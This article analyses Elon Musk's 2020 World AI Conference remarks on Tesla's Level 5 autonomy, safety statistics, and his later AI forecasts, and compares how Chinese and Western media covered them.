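# Elon Musk's video remarks at the opening of the 2020 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

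## The video interview and what Musk said about self-driving

On 9 July 2020, Elon Musk, chief executive of the US electric carmaker Tesla, appeared by video at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. He answered five questions about Tesla and artificial intelligence. In the answer that drew the most attention, he said Tesla was "very close" to a car that can drive itself anywhere and would complete the "basic functionality" for it that year.

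### The conference and Tesla's factory

Chinese central government bodies and the city of Shanghai have jointly hosted WAIC every year since 2018. Officials, researchers and company heads give speeches there, and firms show their products. In 2020 the Shanghai government moved the event online because of COVID-19, as the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce announced in *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020 Summit Online* (2020). The opening ceremony still had a physical venue, the Shanghai Expo Center. According to Xinhua's *Shanghai hosts online summit on artificial intelligence* (2020), the organisers expected about 200 guests in person and about 3,000 participants online.

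The heads of China's largest internet companies also spoke (Yicai Global, 2020). Jack Ma, the retired chairman of the e-commerce group Alibaba, appeared as a hologram and said the pandemic had compressed 30 to 50 years of digital change into one or two decades. Pony Ma, who runs the games and messaging company Tencent, called in over WeChat, Tencent's own app, and said people must make AI understandable and controllable. Robin Li of the search company Baidu compared AI's position to that of the internet around 2000. Musk appeared in a recording, according to Yicai Global and the Reuters article *Musk says Tesla "very close" to level 5 autonomous driving technology* (2020).

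Shanghai was important to Tesla's business. The company signed for a factory there in July 2018, started building on 7 January 2019 and delivered the first Model 3 sedans to its own employees that December, according to China Daily's *Tesla's Shanghai delivery highlights Shanghai efficiency* (2020). No foreign carmaker had previously owned a Chinese car plant outright. Li Qiang, the city's Communist Party secretary, met Musk at the factory in January 2020. Six months later Li gave a speech at the WAIC opening, as the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization reported in *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020* (2020).

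By the summer the plant could build 200,000 Model 3s a year, and Tesla was adding lines for the Model Y, according to its letter to shareholders, *Q2 2020 Update* (2020). The company's main factory, in Fremont, California, had been closed for nearly half the quarter, according to the same letter. In its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, Tesla (2020) called the Model 3 the best-selling electric vehicle in China from April to June. It also expected local lenders to continue financing much of the Shanghai factory, and had already arranged loan facilities of 9 billion and 2.25 billion yuan. Tesla's revenue in China that quarter was $1.4 billion, about 23% of its total and twice as much as a year before, according to China Services Info's *Tesla Inc* (2020).

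### Five questions

Some reports called Musk's appearance an address, but it was a question-and-answer session. The fullest transcript, in English and Chinese, is on the news page of a Chinese robotics event, the World Robot Conference's *马斯克:今年搞定L5级自动驾驶基本功能,正组建中国研发团队* (2020). After an exchange of greetings the host asked:

1. How does Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, work in China?
2. How confident is Musk that Level 5 autonomy will come, and when?
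3. How far have perception, cognition and action, the three "building blocks" of AI and robotics, progressed?
4. How does Autopilot stimulate the development of AI algorithms and chips, and what does it teach about AI?
5. How is the Shanghai factory doing, and does it use AI in manufacturing?

Teslarati, in *Tesla's Elon Musk talks Autopilot and Level 5 Autonomy* (2020), contrasted the format with Musk's appearance at WAIC a year earlier, an improvised debate with Jack Ma. In 2020 the host moved from each answer straight to the next question without challenging Musk, so he never had to explain what he meant by "basic functionality".

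### What "Level 5" means

The phrase comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. The edition in force in July 2020, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels sort driving systems by what the machine does, what the human must still do, and where the system may operate. At Level 0 the car offers at most warnings and momentary emergency help. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted.

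Levels 2, 4 and 5 matter most for Musk's claim. The fuller definitions here come from the next edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which kept the same six levels.

At Level 2, which included Autopilot, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises all the time. The system can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on a road, so the driver has to watch for the rest and step in at once. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety agency, sums up the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor."

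A Level 4 car does all the driving and handles its own emergencies, but only within set limits, which engineers call its operational design domain. These might be a mapped district, a motorway or a range of weather. Inside them, the person in the car is a passenger and may sleep. If something fails, or the car is about to leave its permitted area and nobody takes the wheel, it stops itself safely. SAE International's examples include a car that parks itself and a driverless vehicle that follows a fixed route around a university campus.

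A Level 5 car must be able to drive itself on any road in its region of the world, at any hour and in any weather in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. It may pull over and wait in conditions that would stop a human too, such as a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road.

Under these definitions, a car that can perform every manoeuvre is still a Level 2 car if its maker relies on a driver to supervise it, because the level depends on how the driving is divided between the person and the car, not on what the car can do. The definition of Level 5 also does not specify a crash rate. Musk spent a good part of his answer on the separate question of how safe such a car has to be.

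### The Level 5 answer

Musk first said he was "extremely confident" that Level 5, "or essentially complete autonomy", would happen, and that he thought it would happen very quickly. He then said of Tesla, "I feel like we are very close to level five autonomy." He added that he remained confident that "we will have the basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this ...". CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Talks Tesla AI Chip, Autonomy Level 5* (2020), a partial transcript, has the same wording for all three statements.

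"Basic functionality" could mean that by December 2020 Tesla's software would handle every part of driving in some form, such as turning at junctions and obeying traffic lights, perhaps badly and with a human watching. A car like that could still be at Level 2. The phrase could also mean, more strongly, that the car would be able to drive without the human by then.

Musk's other statements from that month favour the weak reading. In tweets on 2 July, which CleanTechnica reprinted, he wrote that Tesla was rewriting nearly all of the Autopilot software and could probably release the new version in two to four months. After that, he wrote, the question would be "what functionality is proven safe enough to enable for owners". He was therefore treating building a function and proving it safe enough to switch on as separate milestones. Teslarati took him to mean a "feature-complete" version of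 Full Self-Driving, the more advanced driving software that Tesla sold as an option. Still, a listener who heard "very close to level five" and "complete this year" in consecutive sentences could reasonably have taken the strong reading, and Musk did not rule it out.

Tesla's cars were not yet fully self-driving at the time. The *Q2 2020 Update* presented it as progress that cars with the Full Self-Driving option would now either stop at an intersection or drive through it without the driver's confirmation, when the system judged that safe. Tesla hoped to eventually remove the need for confirmation altogether.

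Musk then said he did not think regulators would accept a car merely as safe as a human driver. He asked whether they would require it to be two, three, five or ten times as safe, and how much data it would take to convince them. He called these the real questions about Level 5 but did not answer them. His promise for 2020 therefore covered what the software could do, and he gave no date for regulators' approval.

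He was more definite about the engineering. "There are no fundamental challenges remaining", he said, only "many small problems". The work left was to solve them, put the whole system together and deal with what he called the long tail. By this he meant that a car soon copes with the vast majority of situations, but very odd ones keep turning up, each of them rare and of a great many kinds.

This is also where his argument is weakest. A company building a Level 4 service can avoid much of the long tail of odd situations by keeping its cars out of snow, or out of districts it has not mapped. Level 5 allows no such exclusions, so handling those situations is most of what separates it from Level 4. It is fair to call each one a small problem, but that description leaves out how many remain and how long they take to find.

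Musk thought the way to find these problems was to drive on real roads. "Nothing is more complex and weird than the real world", he said, and any simulation contains only part of that complexity. His point about simulation is sound, because engineers can simulate only the kinds of event they have thought of or recorded, and the events that defeat a self-driving car are often ones nobody thought of. The argument also suited Tesla, which by its own count had more than a million cars on the road. But cars encounter rare events slowly on real roads, while a simulator can replay a strange junction ten thousand times in an afternoon once engineers know it is strange.

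He finished by saying he was "absolutely confident" that Tesla could reach Level 5 with "the hardware that is in Tesla today", by improving the software alone. Tesla was then fitting its cars with Hardware 3, a computer of its own design. In a tweet that CleanTechnica reproduced, a viewer named James Stephenson read the claim more broadly, taking Musk to mean the sensors in every Tesla built since October 2016. Either way, the claim mattered to people who had already bought a car, because it implied that they would need no new equipment. Musk's only support for it was his remark later in the interview that Tesla was not yet using all of the computer's capacity. Spare capacity helps, but nobody can know how much computing the long tail requires until somebody has solved it.

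### The march of 9s

Musk described the safety question as a "march of 9s". He asked whether the car has 99.99% safety or 99.99999%, and "How many 9s do you want?" He did not say what the percentages measured or what would count as a failure. If, for illustration, they are the chance of driving one mile without a failure, then 99.99% means one failure in 10,000 miles and 99.99999% means one in 10 million, a thousandfold difference.

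His other question, how much data regulators would need, has a standard statistical answer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, also define reliability as the chance of no failure in a given mile. Call it R. The chance of driving n miles in a row without a failure is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A long clean run is good evidence only if a less reliable car would have been unlikely to manage it. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a car with reliability of exactly R would get through without a failure only 5% of the time. In general, for a confidence level C:

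n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When C is 95%, the top of the fraction is about −3, and for a very reliable car the bottom is almost exactly minus the failure rate. So the answer is about three times the average distance between failures.

| Reliability per mile | One failure in | Failure-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 10,000 miles | about 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 100,000 miles | about 300,000 |
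| 99.9999% | 1 million miles | about 3 million |
| 99.99999% | 10 million miles | about 30 million |
| 99.9999989% (US road deaths, 2013) | about 92 million miles | about 275 million |

Each extra 9 of reliability multiplies the required test distance by ten. These distances are minimums because they assume no failures during the test. A single failure raises the requirement from about three times the interval between failures to about 4.7 times, or about 47 million miles for the higher of Musk's two figures.

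Whether 99.99999% is a demanding standard depends on what "failure" means. Kalra and Paddock give rates of 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. If a failure is a crash, a car at 99.99% would crash about 50 times as often as a human, while a car at 99.99999% would crash one-nineteenth as often, which is better than the strictest multiple Musk mentioned. If a failure is a death, the 99.99999% car would be about nine times as deadly as a human driver.

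The same formula gives the mileage needed to test Musk's multiples. Showing that a car matches the human death rate takes the 275 million failure-free miles in the last row. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a car is twice as safe takes about 550 million miles, and ten times as safe about 2.75 billion. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that developers also need other methods.

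A fleet of a million cars covers 275 million miles after each car has driven only 275. But in 2020 those cars had drivers who were supposed to step in before anything went wrong, so a clean record was evidence about the car and the driver together. To learn what the car would have done alone, a company has to review the moments when drivers took over and work out what would have happened if they hadn't.

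### Autopilot in China, the chip, Dojo and the factory

Musk said Autopilot worked "reasonably well" in China, but less well than in the United States. It worked best in California, he said, because the engineers were there and got features working locally before extending them to the rest of the world. He said Tesla was building up an engineering team in China to do original design, not just convert American work, and he twice invited listeners to apply for jobs. SAE International does not require a Level 5 car to work outside its own region of the world, so the weaker results in China did not contradict his Level 5 forecast. But they did suggest that Tesla would have to repeat much of the work in each new region.

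Musk said Tesla had designed its own chips because it had found nothing on the market that could run its neural networks, the trained programs that interpret the camera images, at a reasonable cost and power consumption. Conventional processors would have drawn several hundred watts, cut the car's range and filled the boot with computers and cooling equipment. Tesla's computer has two chips with circuits specialised for dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results. Neural networks repeat this operation an enormous number of times. Tesla had switched on the second chip only a few months earlier, and Musk expected that making full use of the computer would take "at least another year or so". That estimate is later than his date for the basic functionality of Level 5, which again fits the weak reading better.

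The computer in the car runs networks that Tesla has already trained. The company was developing a separate machine, called Dojo, to train networks on vast amounts of video. Musk said Dojo's main limits were heat and the speed of communication between chips, and that Tesla was designing new cooling systems and data connections to ease them.

Asked what this had taught him about AI, Musk described neural networks as a form of compression. A network takes in a large amount of visual information through the car's cameras, discards most of it and keeps a small set of numbers, a "vector space", that describes what is relevant. The car then uses that description to make decisions. He thought human minds do much the same, called the formulas of physics "compression algorithms for reality", and then talked about hydrogen and sentience.

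Musk spoke warmly about the Shanghai factory but was not very specific. He said he was "incredibly proud" of the team and wanted to visit as soon as possible. Tesla expected to use more AI and smarter software in its factories over time, but he thought it would "take a while" to use them effectively because a factory is a complicated collective of people and machines.

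## What Musk said about machine intelligence

Only the host's third question, on perception, cognition and action, was about AI in general. Musk said he was not sure he agreed with these categories, but he used them. He mostly described the field as it stood in 2020 and gave no dates for what would come next.

### Perception, cognition and action

Musk said AI had made "incredible progress" in recognising objects. According to the World Robot Conference transcript, he thought an advanced image recognition system was "better than almost any human, even in an expert field". He said much the same about sound and any other signal a computer can receive as a stream of data. He saw the open question as how efficiently such a system can be trained, meaning how many computers it takes and how many hours they must run.

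That was a fair claim about narrow tests, in which a program sorts clear pictures into categories it has already learned. But it is in tension with what he had just said about driving. If software could already recognise things better than almost any human, the unusual situations Tesla's cars still couldn't handle must have been hard mainly for another reason, such as the need to work out what an unfamiliar scene means and what will happen next. That is closer to cognition, which Musk called "probably the weakest area".

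Musk expressed doubts about machine cognition by asking whether the system can understand concepts, reason effectively, and be creative in a way that makes sense. He answered only the last question, saying that many AIs were very creative but did not "curate their creative actions very well", so people found the results not quite right. He added that "it will become right though".

He discussed action in terms of games. He said AI would be superhuman at any game with rules it could understand, even without counting its faster reactions, provided that the game had limited "degrees of freedom" and somebody put enough effort into building the player. He had explained the first condition at WAIC a year earlier, saying that draughts has few enough possible positions for computers to solve it completely, chess has vastly more, Go vastly more than chess, and reality the most. Musk saw the history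 of AI as progress along this scale.

The scale doesn't account for the clear scoring that makes games easy for AI. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Much of the work people do has no such clear score.

### Sentience and jobs

At the end of his answer on Autopilot, after comparing physics to data compression, Musk argued that a true physics simulation of the universe, given enough computing and time, would eventually produce sentience. "The proof of that is us", he said. He said the universe began with quarks and electrons and was mostly hydrogen for a long while. Then exploding stars made heavier elements, and some of those "learned to talk". He ended by asking at what point between hydrogen and humans sentience had appeared.

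CleanTechnica noted that one widely shared video lost its sound during this passage, just after the comparison with physics. The World Robot Conference transcript includes the missing part. CleanTechnica also understood Musk to say that the universe is sentient, but in the transcript, which is garbled at this point, he seems to be asking whether it is.

The existence of humans shows that physical processes can produce sentience. It doesn't show that a simulation of those processes would, because a simulation can lack the properties of the thing it simulates. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't get anyone wet. People will accept Musk's step if they think sentience depends only on how a system processes information, but not if they think it depends on what the system is made of. Brown's more practical objection, in *Elon Musk's worldview on A.I. explained in 6 minutes*, was that physicists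 do not have a finished set of equations to simulate. Their best theory of particles contains numbers that they can only measure. Brown thought Musk had jumped from unfinished research to its hoped-for result, and saw the same habit in Musk's plans for self-driving cars and automated factories.

At the end of his answer about the Shanghai factory, Musk said that over time "there will be both more jobs and having jobs will be optional". He rejected the idea that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, arguing that if it did, a tenfold rise in population would leave 90% of people unemployed. He also pointed out that 90% or more of people once worked on farms, compared with only 2% or 3% now. He said his biggest worry about growth in the short to medium term was finding enough people to hire.

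The farming example only partly supports the first half of his forecast, because displaced farm workers found jobs that machines could not do, while sufficiently capable AI might do the new jobs as well. The second half depends on who pays the people who choose not to work, which Musk did not discuss in Shanghai. He offered an answer in November 2023, when he told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak that AI could bring a "universal high income" (Fortune, 2023).

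### Where he said "vastly smarter"

In the fullest transcript of the July 2020 interview, Musk does not forecast that AI will become vastly smarter than humans or warn that it is dangerous. He made that forecast at WAIC the year before, and again in a newspaper interview later in July 2020.

Musk debated Jack Ma for 45 minutes at the WAIC opening ceremony on 29 August 2019, according to *Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai* (He and He, 2019). *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans* (Boreham and Ding) printed the text. Musk said people wrongly pictured AI as a smart human, when it would be "much smarter than the smartest human" and, a little later, "vastly smarter". He compared humans trying to understand such an AI to chimpanzees trying to understand humans, and thought the real gap would probably be much greater. He also said humans would be too slow for it. Speech carries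 perhaps a few hundred bits per second, while computers can exchange a trillion, so a computer talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. As a remedy, he proposed a fast connection between brain and computer, which his company Neuralink was trying to build.

Ma was not worried about AI. He said it would help people understand themselves, and that humans could not make anything smarter than themselves. "I very much disagree with that", Musk replied. When Ma asked for an example, Musk gave chess and Go, and said computers would soon surpass people "in every single way", a line that Novet (2019) put at the top of a report for CNBC. Ma answered that computers were only "clever", which comes from knowledge, while humans were "smart", which comes from experience. He was no more bothered by losing to a computer at Go than by losing a race to a car.

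Ma was wrong that people cannot build something better than themselves at an intellectual task. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, which its engineers could not have done. Ma's distinction between clever and smart was a better argument, because it raised the question of whether winning at games is good evidence of general intelligence, but he barely developed it. When Musk challenged him to name something that humans do better than computers, Ma replied only that computers were tools, though he later suggested love.

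Musk gave no date in 2019 beyond "soon". The five-year figure comes from his interview with Maureen Dowd of the New York Times, published in late July 2020. In the interview, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Elon Musk*, he said that his work with AI at Tesla made him confident that the world was heading for AI "vastly smarter than humans", and that this was "less than five years from now". He added that this did not mean everything would go to hell in five years, only that "things get unstable or weird". The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*, citing the New York Times, took this to mean by 2025 and contrasted it with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of around 2045 for superintelligence.

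Tesla was an odd basis for such a forecast. Its AI work mostly involved interpreting camera images, and Musk had said in Shanghai that AI already recognised images extremely well. Becoming vastly smarter than humans would depend on cognition, which he had just called AI's weakest area. Musk gave a better clue elsewhere in the interview, when he mentioned that GPT-3, a new language model from the research company OpenAI, had made his partner, the musician Grimes, "quite concerned" about AI.

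### The five-year deadline

The forecast's deadline was July 2025, and it was wrong, as Musk's own later statements show most clearly. In April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, a weaker claim with a later deadline (Fortune, 2024). In July 2025 he launched Grok 4, a chatbot from his company xAI, and argued that it was the smartest in the world, but according to Fortune (2025) he still spoke of an economy without human managers as something for the future. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could be smarter than any individual human "this year", as quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans*.

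Musk has also changed his estimate of when AI will overtake all of humanity combined. In a late 2024 conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, excerpted by New Atlas, he said 2028 or 2029. At Davos he said within five years. In July 2026 he again said within five years, in the interview on which The Economist based *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

| When Musk said it | What AI would surpass | By when |
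|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Humans, "in every single way" | "Soon" |
| July 2020 | Humans, "vastly" | Before late July 2025 |
| April 2024 | Any one human | End of 2025 |
| Late 2024 | All humans combined | 2028 or 2029 |
| January 2026 | Any one human | During 2026 |
| January 2026 | All humans combined | By about January 2031 |
| July 2026 | The sum of human intelligence | Around 2031 |

Where Musk repeated a milestone, he gave a later date the second time. The table does not show a single forecast moving steadily later, however, because the milestones differ.

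*Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript published by CEOInterviews.AI, records his interview with The Economist. Musk guessed that in "roughly five years" AI would do everything better than humans except, perhaps, being human. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and again used chimpanzees to explain why. The interviewer asked whether he still saw a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. Musk said the risk was "not zero", but that he had decided to "look on the bright side" because he saw no way to stop AI. To reduce the danger, he proposed that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release and report any risks to the American and Chinese governments.

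### Cognition in 2026

Musk was right that cognition would improve, and by late 2026 it had improved greatly. The clearest evidence is in mathematics. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a language model first solved a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026. That was ten months after the five-year deadline. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

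On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs checked the logic. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

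For mathematics, these proofs settle Musk's second question from 2020, which was whether AI can reason effectively. It is less clear how much credit Claude deserves for the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the proof is evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together. But OpenAI needed only one prompt for most of the results it released in October.

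Musk's complaint about curation has an answer in mathematics, where an AI can try many ideas and keep the ones that pass Lean, which rejects any step that does not follow. Outside mathematics and programming, there is seldom such a reliable filter. Lean also tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether it is illuminating. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians do not yet know what new ideas are in it.

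Whether any of this makes AI "vastly smarter than humans" is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a test that people had named in advance. Williams takes that possibility seriously but also suggests that the intelligence that solves such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. In *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, the industry analyst Josh Bersin objected to Musk's 2026 forecast, arguing that intelligence also includes judgement and the handling of uncertainty. Ma made a similar point in 2019.

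Musk anticipated this objection in that debate, when he complained that people "just keep moving the goal posts" because chess was a mark of intelligence until computers won at it. The complaint has some force against anyone who would have accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as decisive a year ago and now asks for something else. But Musk's own standard was the comparison with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are behind humans in planning, language and toolmaking as well as in mathematics, so to meet that standard an AI would need a similar lead over people in nearly everything they do.

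## How Chinese and Western media reported the remarks

Reporters took little interest in Musk's views on machine intelligence. On 9 July 2020, Chinese and Western outlets alike led with his remarks on Level 5 autonomy, and most quoted the same few sentences. They differed in the context they added, but the differences only partly followed the expected pattern of Chinese outlets dwelling on Tesla's engineers in China and the Shanghai factory, and Western ones on rivals and Musk's missed deadlines.

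### Chinese reports

In *Musk*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, He Wei (2020) followed the Level 5 forecast with Musk's praise for the "amazing" job Tesla's China team was doing. He Wei expressed no doubt about the forecast and left out the plan to hire engineers. The next day, China Daily's *Quotable quotes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2020) included Musk's line "I really can't say enough good things" but not his thanks to the team, so readers couldn't tell what he was praising.

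Yicai Global, a business news service, also quoted the praise. It reported that Musk had "pledged" more jobs at the Shanghai factory, but he had been talking about jobs in general.

The technology site Leiphone gave more space to engineering. Its article *马斯克:2020年底将完成L5级自动驾驶基本功能开发* (2020) covered the long tail of odd situations, the claim about existing hardware and the new team in China, but quoted only Musk. The World Robot Conference reposted an article by Chedongxi, a Chinese site about car technology, with the transcript. The Chedongxi article put Level 5 before the Chinese team in its headline and reversed the order in its summary. When the investment site Gelonghui reposted it, Gelonghui added that Musk had repeatedly cheered for China. Chedongxi also reported Musk's admission that Autopilot worked better in America. It was less careful about the factory, saying that Tesla already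 used AI there in many ways, when Musk had said only that he expected to use more over time.

CGTN's *Musk says Tesla is 'very close' to full autonomous driving* (2020) breaks the pattern. Although CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster, it left out both the hiring and the praise, and reported five confirmed deaths linked to Autopilot. It also cited a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which suggested that automated vehicles would probably avoid only about a third of the crashes caused by human error. CGTN did not connect this with Musk's question about how safe is safe enough, but a car that avoided a third of all crashes would be 1.5 times as safe as a human driver, which is less than the lowest multiple Musk mentioned. Some of this caution came from a foreign source, however, as CGTN credited Reuters and closely followed its story in the passage on rivals and industry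 doubts.

### Western reports

That story, *Tesla 'very close' to Level 5 autonomous driving technology, Musk says* (Goh and Sun, 2020), named Uber and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as competitors and reported that industry insiders expected the technology to take time. It did not mention hiring or the Shanghai team. But the clip listed in Reuters' video record of the event shows Musk praising that team rather than giving his forecast.

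Goh and Sun also wrote, mistakenly, that Tesla was developing cooling systems for more advanced computers "in cars". Musk was describing Dojo, the machine that trains the software. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Brags That Tesla Is “Very Close” to Full, Level 5*, on the technology site Futurism, repeated the mistake, describing a coming upgrade to the cars' computers. Readers of either article could have concluded that Level 5 needed new equipment in the car, but Musk had claimed it did not.

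Bloomberg published at least two versions of the story. *Tesla ‘very close’ to developing driverless cars, says Elon Musk*, from its reporters in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing, mentioned rivals and said Musk was reaffirming a goal from 2019. *Musk Says Tesla Is ‘Very Close’ to Developing Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, which includes share prices from that day's New York trading, was much harsher. It opened by saying that Musk had made this claim for years without fulfilling it, and noted that Tesla had charged customers thousands of dollars for "Full Self Driving" since 2016. It added that Waymo expected to rely on human safety drivers for many years and that General Motors' Cruise had no timetable for its ride-hailing service. Both versions mentioned original engineering in China, which China Daily, Yicai and CGTN did not.

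BBC's *Elon Musk says full self-driving Tesla tech 'very close'* overstated Musk's forecast. Its first sentence reported him as saying that Tesla could make its vehicles completely autonomous by the end of the year, although he had promised only the "basic functionality". In the same article, Tim Urquhart, an analyst at the research firm IHS Markit, objected to the idea of basic functionality. "There are no basic requirements with level five", he said, because such a system has to be "absolutely bulletproof".

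Futurism and the electric-car site Electrek were more careful about the phrase. Futurism's Tangermann pointed out that Musk had not explained it and thought Musk was probably too optimistic. In *Tesla (TSLA): Elon Musk says ‘very close’ to level 5 autonomy complete*, Electrek took it to mean that Tesla would add city driving to its existing motorway and parking features, but said this would not make the cars fully self-driving.

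| Report | Engineering in China | Praise for Shanghai team | Self-driving rivals | Earlier promises | Doubt about the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Daily | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yicai Global | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leiphone | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chedongxi | Yes | In transcript only | No | No | No |
| CGTN | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reuters | No | In video clip only | Yes | No | Mild |
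| Bloomberg, first version | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bloomberg, second version | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BBC | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Futurism | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electrek | No | No | No | Yes | Mild |

Only Western reports mentioned Musk's earlier promises, which is the clearest difference between the two groups. Western reports were also more often skeptical, though CGTN was more skeptical than Reuters. Two of the five Chinese outlets covered engineering in China, but so did Bloomberg, and two Western sites friendly to Tesla, CleanTechnica and Tesmanian, featured it early and prominently. Coverage seems to have depended on an outlet's readers as well as its country.

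The Western reports in the table also all left out Musk's question about how much safer than a human the car must be, which would have made him look more cautious. Chedongxi reported his view that merely matching human drivers would fall far short, and Yicai reported his point that regulators would need convincing data.

### Recording, quotation and translation

Outlets disagreed about whether Musk was speaking live. Reuters and Bloomberg called the video pre-recorded, China Daily called it a "video conference call", and Tesmanian called it a "live webcast". Reuters and Bloomberg are probably right, because they specified a recording, while anyone watching the interview on a screen could have mistaken it for a call. Yicai described a video speech "live streamed" at the conference, which is also consistent with a recording.

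The first version of Bloomberg's report quoted Musk as "confident" that Tesla would have the basic functionality of "L5 autonomous driving" that year. In the English transcript, he "remains" confident and speaks of "level five autonomy". Bloomberg's wording is closer to the Chinese transcript, so its reporters may have translated him back into English. Omitting "remains" is a small change, but it removes his acknowledgment that he had said this before. The first version also quoted "There are no fundamental challenges" without the "many small problems" that came next. The Next Web's *Elon Musk brags Tesla has ‘figured out’ Level 5 autonomous driving* (2020) copied both quotations and put "figured out" in its headline, though Musk had not said that. Bloomberg's second version has the fuller English quotation, including the small problems and the long tail.

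Yicai joined two statements that were several paragraphs apart, quoting Musk as saying that the basic functionality will be complete this year, "so" Tesla is deep in the tiny details. The quotation omits everything he said in between about safety and unusual situations.

Automotive News' *Tesla's plan for Level 5 not feasible, experts say* (2020) quotes Musk differently, as promising "the functionality, or the basic functionality". If this quotation is accurate, he corrected himself mid-sentence to the weaker claim, and the transcript omits the correction.

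According to a note on the Chinese transcript, Musk had not checked it, and it makes him sound less sure about Level 5. In English, he lists his questions about safety and then says of Level 5, "That it will happen is a certainty." In the Chinese version, he says instead that anyone looking seriously at Level 5 is sure to raise those questions. Later, "absolutely confident" becomes *wo xiangxin*, "I believe". He says in English that there will be more jobs and that having one will be optional, but in the translation he says that AI may create jobs and that people may not need to work. The translation also omits his argument that the number of jobs is not fixed and his worry about finding enough workers.

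Hurried translation seems a more likely explanation than deliberate softening, because some changes strengthen Musk's claims. Where Musk said image recognition was better than "almost any human", the Chinese translation leaves out "almost". Chedongxi's own article also made the forecast firmer by saying that Musk had "announced" the completion of Level 5's basic functions that year.

### The sceptics' reasons

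Engineers on the System Safety mailing list began discussing the BBC report within hours. Paul Bennett wondered how Tesla's claims would compare with UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. That is a more demanding answer to Musk's question about regulators than a count of miles driven. Morgan (2020), in *Elon Musk shoots his mouth (arse?) off*, thought insurers would be the real obstacle and suggested checking whether Tesla's supposed Level 5 car still had a steering wheel and brake pedals. If it did, Tesla might be less confident than it sounded, and would have to show who was in control when the person and the software disagreed. A Level 5 car can still have a steering wheel, but the question about control is a good one.

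Automotive News published an expanded version of Goh and Sun's story that included a statement from Jason Levine, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group. Levine said that companies were still struggling to get Levels 2 and 3 right. He also blamed the US road-safety agency for not requiring cars with driver assistance to monitor their drivers.

The most specific objections concerned Tesla's hardware. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the consultancy Guidehouse Insights, told Automotive News that Tesla's existing cars had no equipment to clean their sensors in bad weather. He also doubted that cameras and radar were enough, and called AI "too brittle" for Tesla's approach to software. That March, he had ranked Tesla last of 18 companies developing self-driving technology. Missy Cummings, who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, said that Tesla's perception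 system coped badly with weather and long shadows. She thought Musk really meant Level 4, and that he wouldn't achieve that either.

These critics mostly took Musk to be promising that the car would drive without a human by December. Their objection that a Tesla would not be Level 5 doesn't refute a weaker promise to complete some undefined "basic functionality". Abuelsamid's point about cleaning is harder to dismiss, because Musk had said without qualification that software alone would be enough, and software can't wipe mud off a camera.

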